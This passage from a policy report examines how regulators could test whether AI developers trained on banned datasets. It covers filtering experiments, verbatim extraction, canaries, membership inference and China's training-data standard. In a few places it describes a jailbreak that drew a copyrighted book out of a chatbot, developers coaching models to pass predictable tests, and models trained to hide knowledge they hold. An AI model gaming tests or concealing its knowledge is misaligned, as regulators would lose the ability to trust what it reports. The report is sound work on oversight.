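Several explanations can be true of the same model. For example, the model may have learned some answers from a listed article and others from a newspaper's summary of that article.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here it is

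LR = P(result | the developer trained on listed documents) / P(result | it did not)

The odds of a breach after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the regulator has learned nothing from the test.

Suppose 10 of 100 developers trained on a listed dataset. A knowledge test flags 80 per cent of the models trained on it and 20 per cent of the others, because some of those learned the answers elsewhere. A guilty developer is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of 4). The test flags 8 guilty developers and 18 innocent ones, so a flagged developer has only a 31 per cent chance of being guilty. If the test doesn't flag a developer, the chance of guilt falls from 10 to 2.7 per cent.

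Suppose the regulator tries to get each model to reproduce a long passage from the dataset word for word. This works on 5 per cent of the models trained on the dataset and 1 in 100,000 of the others, so a success is 5,000 times as likely with a model that was trained on it. A success raises the probability that a model was trained on the dataset from 10 per cent to 99.8 per cent. A failure lowers it only to about 9.5 per cent, because most of the models trained on the dataset fail too.

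The regulator can multiply the ratios from two tests only if the tests don't make the same errors. For example, if the answers to two sets of questions appear in the same encyclopaedia article, both sets would flag the same innocent developers.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from the researchers' list of 6,178. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half. Even applying both steps to all the data would have added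 less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original set. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly when given only the choices, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the models assigned to each answer separately, without showing the choices side by side.

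| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the first two tests. The strong filter reduced scores on the second test to chance, but both filtered models still scored at least 9 points above chance on multiple choice, which is at least six standard deviations with 868 questions. A regulator that treated any score reliably above chance as proof of a breach would have punished developers who had deleted more than 8 per cent of their documents to comply.

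Some relevant papers may have slipped through the filter, but the models may also have been good at eliminating wrong options. Another experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers had a model rewrite the withheld papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers, and scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model's score can rise without the model learning the facts being tested.

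The study also suggests a way to distinguish a model that never learned something from one whose knowledge has been suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, to the unfiltered model. Its scores on the biology questions fell, but quickly recovered when they fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores. A regulator could run this test too. Wikipedia text cannot teach a model the details of an obscure laboratory procedure, so a rise in scores would suggest that the model had already learned them.

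The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of one such run at only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

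The filtered models could still use information they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of withheld papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

### Later experiments with language models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Researchers there used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models that differed only in the filtering. Filtering lowered the score on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, which Anthropic calls a 33 per cent reduction.

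A difference that small is almost useless for enforcement. Even with both models available, a regulator would have to ask each model roughly 3,200 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both answered the same questions. In a real case, the regulator has only one model and doesn't know what the other would have scored.

Of the classifiers Anthropic tested, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents written by a model. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer can therefore report a low error rate in good faith and still fail to remove the dangerous knowledge.

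Filtering can work much better on a broad subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Removing individual medical tokens worked better than removing whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

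Document filters leave more banned content for a model to learn, because it can learn from stray sentences in the documents that pass. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. A regulator that bans research articles should likewise expect a model to learn some of their content from sentences quoted in permitted text.

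In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same. Knowledge tests may therefore be more informative for large models. However, none of the 2026 experiments used a model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in *Deep Ignorance*, and all of these models were far smaller than a leading company's.

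One of Roland and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how much a model can learn about a topic without any text devoted to it. They trained a model on children's stories but left out the category about deadlines and time limits. The model predicted those stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65 per cent of the way through its training. Deadlines are part of ordinary life, so the other stories presumably taught the model most of what it needed.

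#### Training on banned data and removing the result

Roland and colleagues' main invention makes it harder for regulators to tell from a model's answers whether its training data included banned content. It adds small modules to a model and trains each mainly on one subject, such as virology. With the virology module switched off, the model performs much like one trained without virology and is about as resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in certain parameters and then erases it. When used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping general knowledge than filtering did.

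A developer could use either method to train on every listed document and still sell a model that passes the regulator's knowledge test. Whether it had broken the law would depend on the wording of the ban. If lawmakers care only about what the released model can do, they might accept these methods, which work better than filtering when data is mislabelled. If they ban the use of the documents, the regulator can detect the breach only by checking the corpus and the training records.

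### Protein and genome models

Biological models allow cleaner experiments because every sequence in a public database has a label. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of the protein model ESM3-open, who removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences on the US list of dangerous agents and toxins. The ESM3 supplement compares ESM3-open with a model trained with the same amount of computation but without these exclusions. ESM3-open was substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and about as good with other proteins.

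Maiwald and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model ranked mutations by their effect, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. The effect on this test was not significant for models with 150 million parameters or fewer.

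Most of the drop in correlation came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. An influenza test would therefore have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, since the model scored almost the same on influenza whether or not it had trained on viral proteins. A regulator should check that its questions distinguish two models with known training data before using them on a third.

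The models also learned something about viruses from data on other organisms. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much, though its training data contained no protein labelled as viral.

#### Evo 2

The genome model Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model initially did badly on them. Wei, Che and colleagues tried two ways to recover the missing ability in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025).

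The researchers first fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on others. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one AI chip, it predicted the sequences of an unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. This worked only when the fine-tuning data included close relatives of that species. When the researchers withheld a whole genus from one viral family, 1,000 steps improved the predictions by about 20 per cent. When they did the same with another family, 2,000 steps did not improve the predictions significantly.

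Their second method left Evo 2 unchanged. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the model's internal numbers to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. The probe did about as well as models trained without any filtering. Some of its information came from the 5,600 mutations with known effects that the researchers used to fit it, and the rest presumably came from biology that viruses share with other organisms. A regulator could easily mistake the probe's accuracy for proof that Evo 2 had trained on human viruses.

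Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. They then tested whether it could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus, which was not in its training data, escape the immune system. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation. The original model did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning recovered some of the missing ability, raising the score to 59 per cent, but a specialised tool reached 80 per cent.

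Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance in their protein models, spending no more than about $80 on computing for the largest. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from such results that excluding data slows or deters misuse of open-weight models but doesn't block it. A regulator that finds viral knowledge in a modified copy of an open model should test the original release before accusing its developer.

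### Inferring what was removed

A model can sometimes reconstruct a fact that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out their reasoning or having any of the distances in the prompt. In another experiment, a model trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could state the function that connected them.

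These inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, so they don't show that a model could reconstruct a long laboratory protocol from scattered hints. But a general pattern is much easier to infer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of risky economic choices, without any description of the behaviour, and the model then described itself as risk-seeking. Loss aversion, like risk-seeking, is a pattern in economic choices.

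### Distillation as a route back

Developers often train one model on another's outputs. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection made Beam partly by distilling two other models, one trained for capability and one for safety. If a teacher model writes out a listed finding, the student model can learn it even if the student's developer never held the listed document. A filter can catch the finding in the teacher's output if it recognises it in the new wording.

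A model can pick up a trait from training text that a filter would have no reason to remove. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait and trained a second model on the remaining numbers, and it developed the same preference. The effect appeared when the two models started from the same or nearly the same parameters, but generally did not appear when they came from different base models.

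Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small share of tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have chosen different ones. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. These experiments transferred preferences and general tendencies, so they give a regulator little reason to think that a table of laboratory measurements could be passed on through unrelated numbers.

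Distilling one model (the teacher) into another can also fail to pass on some of the teacher's knowledge. Rathi and Radford describe research by Lee and colleagues, who suppressed a capability in a teacher model and then distilled that model into a new one. The new model could match one trained only on harmless data. A regulator therefore needs to know about the teacher's outputs as well as its training data.

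### Evidence about particular documents

Questions about a subject can seldom identify a source. Three other methods look for traces of a particular text.

#### Verbatim extraction

In extraction, a tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. A long match is very unlikely to happen by chance. A model that had never seen the passage but had a 70 per cent chance of predicting each token correctly would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about once in 56 million attempts.

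In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether open-weight models could reproduce passages from books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had at least a 50 per cent chance of correctly continuing passages that made up 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Both novels are in Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. A regulator can't conclude much when a model fails to reproduce an obscure book, because it may have trained on the book without memorising it.

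Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues extended the method to commercial chatbots in a study published in January 2026. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 per cent and Grok 3 about 70 per cent. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. These differences may reflect the companies' safeguards as well as their training data.

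A match between a model's answer and a banned document shows that the text was in the training data, but the developer might have got it from a permitted page that quoted the document. The regulator should choose passages that appear nowhere else and are hard to predict, which rules out standard safety warnings and stretches of DNA shared by many species. It should also try the same method on similar unpublished passages, which ought to produce no matches.

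Developers can make extraction less likely without removing any listed content. Reflection deleted duplicates from Beam's corpus partly to reduce memorisation. This is good practice for privacy and copyright, but it makes a failed extraction even weaker evidence that the content was absent. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests whether sequences from plasmids and from viruses that infect bacteria can be extracted from Evo 2. Evo 2's training corpus is public, so researchers can check every match against it. A regulator with access to a company's corpus could do the same.

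#### Planted markers

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a canary (a unique marker string) in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Users later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string.

A model that reproduces a canary's 32 random characters must have trained on text containing them, because nobody could guess the string. But people may have copied the string to other web pages, so that text might have been a discussion of BIG-bench rather than the tests themselves. The method mostly catches careless developers, because a developer can delete every canary with a simple search and keep the documents.

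Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal to plant canaries in dangerous material would work better if each canary were picked randomly from a larger set. A laboratory could generate 1,000 strings, put a random one in its dataset and give the other 999 to the regulator. The regulator would later measure the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the dataset, the planted string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If the laboratory does this for two datasets with separate strings, the chance that both planted strings rank first by chance is one in a million. Each planted string would have to appear often enough for a model to learn it, and the regulator would need access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

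#### Membership inference

In membership inference, the tester looks for weaker traces than verbatim copying. The simplest version measures how well a model predicts a document. If the prediction is unusually good, the tester concludes that the model trained on the document. Other versions compare the prediction with a second model's, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict.

In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data are public. For most kinds of text, the methods did little better than chance. A large model usually trains on a document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so each document has only a slight effect on the model, and later training weakens that effect. The overfitting test for training transcripts avoids part of this problem by using checkpoints saved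 soon after the model trained on each document. Overlap between documents is another problem, because a model trained on ten articles that quote an eleventh will predict the eleventh well too, even if the eleventh was not in its training data.

Stronger methods help somewhat. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues reported on tests that used many reference models, trained with and without particular documents. In realistic conditions, their method still ranked a training document above one outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training many reference models as large as a leading company's would be extremely expensive for a regulator.

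The false-alarm rate is an even bigger obstacle to enforcement. To measure it, the regulator needs documents that the model certainly did not train on but that resemble the listed ones. Researchers have often used documents written after the model's training ended. Those differ from earlier ones in vocabulary and subject, and in 2024 Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple programs could tell the two groups apart without using the model, and did so better than published attacks.

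A wrong estimate of a method's false positive rate can ruin a case. Suppose a method flags 10 per cent of training documents and the regulator believes that it flags 1 per cent of others, a likelihood ratio of 10. If it in fact flags 5 per cent of the banned documents that the developer excluded, the ratio is only 2. For this reason, Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that such methods can't prove that a model trained on someone's data. They recommended randomly chosen canaries and verbatim extraction instead, because testers can put a sound upper limit on the false positive rates of those methods.

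### Which findings could support a penalty

| Finding | What it could justify |
|---|---|
| A score above chance on a listed subject | More testing |
| A score well above a closely matched reference model's on arbitrary details | A targeted search of the corpus, and a demand that the developer explain the result |
| Long verbatim passages found only in a listed document | A penalty for using the document, unless the developer can show another source |
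| A randomly chosen canary that ranks first, under a test fixed in advance | A penalty, if the odds of an accident are low enough and the string has not spread elsewhere |
| Membership inference | A choice of which documents to search for first |
| A low score or a failed extraction | No penalty, and no certificate of compliance |

A regulator with access to the corpus should normally check it to confirm a finding from model testing before imposing a fine. Extraction and canaries matter most when the developer has deleted its data or is abroad and won't cooperate. The law could then treat a strong match as enough evidence for a fine, provided the developer has a chance to rebut it. If a ban covers listed information in any wording, the regulator would still have to show that the model learned the information from text rather than inferring it.

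#### A narrow pathogen dataset

Suppose a laboratory has measured how 10,000 mutations affect one viral protein, and the data belong to a high Biosecurity Data Level. A good biological model might predict which mutations do the most harm to the protein without having trained on the data. It couldn't predict the small random errors in each measurement. The regulator could therefore ask the model for the last recorded digit of 200 values. A model that hadn't trained on the data would get about 20 right by guessing, and would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 35 or more right.

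Such a result would be good evidence that the model had trained on the table or a copy of it. The regulator should then search the corpus, including the model-written data, for the same numbers. A canary in the published table would add evidence that doesn't depend on the model recalling digits. Even if the model reproduced neither the numbers nor the canary, the developer could still have used the data.

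#### Loss aversion

Almost any language model can explain loss aversion. If 99 per cent of models trained on the listed articles can do so, compared with 97 per cent of models trained without them, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. A correct explanation would then raise a regulator's estimate of the probability of a breach from 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent. A harder test of persuasion would have much the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as a readiness to write toxic text.

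The regulator could still look for traces of a particular article on loss aversion. If the model reproduced a long passage from the article's methods section or an unpublicised number from its results, that might show that the developer had used the article. Famous studies would be the worst ones to test, since the model could have learned their wording and numbers from textbooks and lecture notes. An obscure article would give clearer evidence if the model reproduced it, but the model is less likely to have memorised it.

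## Combining the checks: China's standard and a stricter design

A regulator needs rules for using documents, data audits and model tests together. If a model seems to know too much about banned content, the regulator has to re-examine the corpus, and even a clean corpus leaves open whether the developer trained on something else. China has such rules in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could influence public opinion. The standard allows far too much of the content it lists to enforce a strict ban, but it is a working example with published pass marks.

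### What GB/T 45654-2025 requires

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 "safety risks", of which 29 apply to training data. Some would appear on many countries' lists, such as promoting terrorism, invading privacy and infringing copyright. Others are political speech, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The list therefore serves partly to censor, though a government could apply the same procedure to a different list.

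| Check | What the assessor examines | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | At least 10% of the company's own assessments of its data sources | The company used no source with more than 5% listed content |
| Data check by hand | At least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Data check by machine | At least 10% of each type of data, using keywords or classifiers | At least 98% acceptable |
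| Output test | Answers to at least 1,000 questions by hand, and to at least 1,000 by machine | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Refusal test | At least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer | At least 95% of the first set refused, and at most 5% of the second |

A source can be a website, a supplier or a public dataset. The company samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must drop it if more than 5 per cent of the content is listed. It must then filter all the remaining data. For data the company collected itself, assessors also pick at least 1,000 items and check that each has a record of when and where it came from. For purchased data, they review at least a tenth of the contracts, along with the seller's written commitments about the data.

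The standard is less binding than its wording suggests. A standards seller's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as a recommended national standard. The standard's main text contains the 5 per cent limit for sources and the 90 per cent mark for outputs, but the sample sizes and the other pass marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Companies still have strong reasons to follow such documents. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out that a 2024 predecessor also had no legal force, but was the only official text with detailed criteria for a security assessment that the law required.

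A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers training data in more detail. China issued the final version in April 2025, but the Georgetown translators had found no public copy by that November, so CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) translates a 2024 draft. The draft would require companies to label every item of data with its source, such as a web address, the name of a dataset and its owner, or a user's identity number. For text generated by another model, companies would record which version generated it and when they obtained it. Assessors would check at least 100 items from each type of source. A regulator enforcing a different ban could copy these rules almost unchanged, because an inspector who finds a banned document needs to know how it got into the training data.

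### What a pass proves

A company passes the data check by hand if no more than 160 of 4,000 items are listed content. If p is the prevalence in the whole corpus, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>4000 − i</sup>, summed from i = 0 to 160

| Prevalence of listed content | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | About 50% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
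| 5% | 0.2% |

The check distinguishes a corpus with 3 per cent listed content from one with 5 per cent very well. But in a corpus of 10 billion documents, 3 per cent is 300 million documents. The check may suit a government that mainly wants to limit how much objectionable text shapes a model's general outlook, but it would be useless for keeping out a few thousand dangerous papers.

A company that draws its own samples could also keep drawing new ones until one passes. If 4.5 per cent of its data were banned content, ten independent samples would give it about an even chance of passing at least once.

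The machine check covers so much data that chance hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on the classifier. Its limit of 2 per cent therefore does not necessarily make it the stricter check. Suppose 3 per cent of a corpus is listed content. A classifier that catches 60 per cent of it and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else would flag 1.9 per cent of the corpus, so the corpus would pass. It would fail with a perfect classifier, which would flag the full 3 per cent. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless text would fail even a corpus with no listed content. A regulator that sets a pass mark for machine checks therefore has to choose the classifier too.

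Reviewing a tenth of the source records is even less likely to reveal a single breach. If a company has 200 sources and kept one that it should have dropped, an assessor who reads 20 records has a 10 per cent chance of reading the one for that source, and will find the breach only if the company recorded it honestly.

A model with detailed knowledge of a banned subject can pass every model test if its developer has trained it to refuse the right questions. A refusal contains no listed content, so it would presumably count as an acceptable answer in the output test. A model can't pass by refusing everything, because the standard lets it refuse at most 5 per cent of the ordinary questions, which include ones on Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups. A model that was never trained on the banned subject might still fail by inventing an objectionable answer.

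### Filing and official testing

Companies usually have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they launch a public chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the CAC's central office and its generative AI service with the provincial office.

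*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed description of the process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It says that a company gives the provincial regulator a self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, and accounts for testing the model before launch. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts it and tries again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat these steps for a long time. The lawyers expected political content to be the main concern, and they complained that the procedure kept changing.

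Press reports from the same period describe the same emphasis. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that officials also examined training data and safety procedures, but that many of their questions were about politics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the Financial Times that it failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after guesswork, according to Euronews (2024). Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a report that the regulator had to limit how many questions a model could decline during testing. The later standard addresses the same problem with its 5 per cent limit on refusals.

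Developers can coach a model to pass a predictable test. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that help companies train chatbots to do this. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions that the assessor updates every month, but a model can still do well on new questions about the same 31 risks by learning which subjects to avoid. This kind of coaching doesn't help a developer pass a search of the training corpus.

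The workload has grown quickly. Bit Wise counted 190 successful filings by August 2024, when one lawyer already thought the regulator was struggling to keep up. By 31 October 2026 the number had reached 1,245, with another 955 applications registered, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). If two people each read 4,000 text items per service, at three minutes an item, checking those 1,245 services would take about 498,000 hours, or a year's work for some 280 people. Companies therefore have to do much of the checking.

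### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The State Council of China announced that it would examine companies' filings, content review systems and training data security. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase covered training data, missing filings, data poisoning (planting harmful material in a dataset to corrupt a model) and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second covered misinformation, impersonation and other harmful output.

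The published results mostly concern output. In the first phase, officials removed more than 14,000 AI products and 6 million pieces of content, but only nine illegal open-source datasets, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie had tightened their review of training data, but it doesn't list what they removed. The reports don't mention any company that had to retrain a model because of its training data. Officials can count deleted posts and closed accounts much more easily than they can check a training corpus, so a campaign judged by its totals will tend to focus on posts and accounts.

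China's police separately inspected AI services that had already completed the filing process. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported that more than 60 per cent of the companies it inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data. One leading developer had relied entirely on suppliers to vet and train its outsourced data labellers. The figure combines several kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how many companies trained on banned content, and the police may have picked companies they already suspected. Still, it suggests that a completed filing is poor evidence of good records.

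The bureau drew the same conclusion. According to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), a Chinese news report, the bureau called filing an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It found that most companies focused on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and had no verifiable control over how data moved and who used it. It warned that inspectors would disregard any internal rule that a company could not prove it had carried out, and might treat the rule as evidence of mismanagement. Other regulators should adopt this principle, because companies would then gain nothing from writing an impressive policy and ignoring it.

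New Chinese rules on police cybersecurity inspections took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), the police can give a company three working days' notice and then test how well it reviews content. They can also visit its premises with at least two officers and a written notice, and may hire outside technical firms that have passed background checks. These general cybersecurity powers would let inspectors enter a company's premises, but wouldn't by themselves show whether a finished model was trained on the data on its servers.

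CSET, the Georgetown center that translated the standard, considered it unclear from the start whether China could enforce the stricter measures, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in its AI industry. The police findings support that doubt. A company that releases a new model every few months has little time to document its data properly, and the regulator has more than a thousand services to supervise, which leaves little time for checks.

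### Do Chinese models still know censored facts?

Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the foreign models at most 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models.

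A model could answer wrongly because its training data lacked the facts. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language internet, so the data might not have covered some protests. But the Chinese models also refused much more than foreign models when the questions were in English, and the difference shrank on less sensitive subjects. Missing data alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

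Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested directly for hidden knowledge. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, listed more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention, and asked each question ten times. For one small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the answers included 26 per cent of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China's censored subjects, its answers included 73 per cent. Those examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have learned them.

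The researchers also tried simpler methods on three larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. Showing a model 16 honest answers to unrelated questions, or having it continue a piece of text instead of replying as a chatbot, brought out many more facts. These results show that a lot of censored knowledge survives in the models. But the researchers had chosen questions that a Qwen model sometimes answered truthfully, so the results can't show how much other knowledge the companies' filters kept out.

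Chinese companies don't rely on training alone to keep such knowledge from users. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that five popular chatbots use separate filters on questions, search results and answers. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before a filter replaced it with an error message. The chatbots could search the web during these tests, so a leaked answer doesn't prove the model learned the facts in training. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable content from such large training datasets.

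Frequent refusal isn't a reliable sign of strong safeguards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models and found that the strictest were not the hardest to get around. China's standard may well achieve its main purpose, since most users will accept a refusal, but a ban on dangerous knowledge has to work against people determined to get around it.

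### A stricter design

Suppose a law forbids all use of a short list of pathogen datasets, with a dated edition of the list and a fingerprint for every entry. To check compliance, a regulator would have to search all the training data, rather than apply stricter versions of China's pass marks to a general sample. It would also need evidence that the data it searched is the data the developer used.

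Before training, the developer deposits commitments to its data, code and random seed. After training, the regulator runs five checks, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

| Check | Who undergoes it | What leads to a closer look | Evasion it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliance file: compare counts, invoices, logs and computing time | Every developer | Totals that disagree, missing suppliers, unexplained training | A filter that never ran, or a large undeclared dataset |
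| 2. Corpus search: verify the commitments, search for listed text and rerun the saved filter | Every developer | Any match, changed files, or documents that the filter should have removed | Listed files left in the data, or a folder swapped before the visit |
| 3. Knowledge test, with controls and permission to fine-tune | Every model before release | A score well above the reference model's on details that nobody could infer | Listed knowledge that entered by paraphrase, distillation or a hidden dataset |
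| 4. Close reading: screen the corpus with the regulator's classifier, then read flagged items and near misses | Suspicious cases and a random selection | Reworded listed content, or a source that the inventory omits | Paraphrases, translations and disguised files |
| 5. Training check: rerun segments and question staff and suppliers | Suspicious cases and a random selection | Results that don't match the saved checkpoints | A clean corpus shown to inspectors while the developer trained on another |

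Every developer should undergo the corpus search because it requires few resources once a computer can read the data. With the *Infini-gram mini* method, 75 servers could index Beam's final text mixture in about a day. The knowledge test should come after the search, so that the regulator can remove questions whose answers appear in permitted documents. It should finish before release, while the developer can still correct a problem without recalling the model.

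If a model scores high on the test, inspectors should search the training corpus again for the source of its answers. If they find a permitted document that contains the answers, they can close the inquiry. If they find a reworded copy of a listed dataset, they have evidence that the developer used banned content. If they find neither, the most likely remaining explanations are a hidden dataset and text from another model, and the regulator should move on to the training check. Without searching the corpus first, the regulator might pay for expensive training reruns when a permitted textbook explains the score.

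The regulator should not limit the last two checks to developers it suspects, because a developer could avoid suspicion by forging a consistent file, showing a clean corpus and training its model to answer as if it had never seen the banned content. It should also choose some developers at random, perhaps one in five each year, but only after they have deposited their commitments and checkpoints. An insider's report should also trigger both checks.

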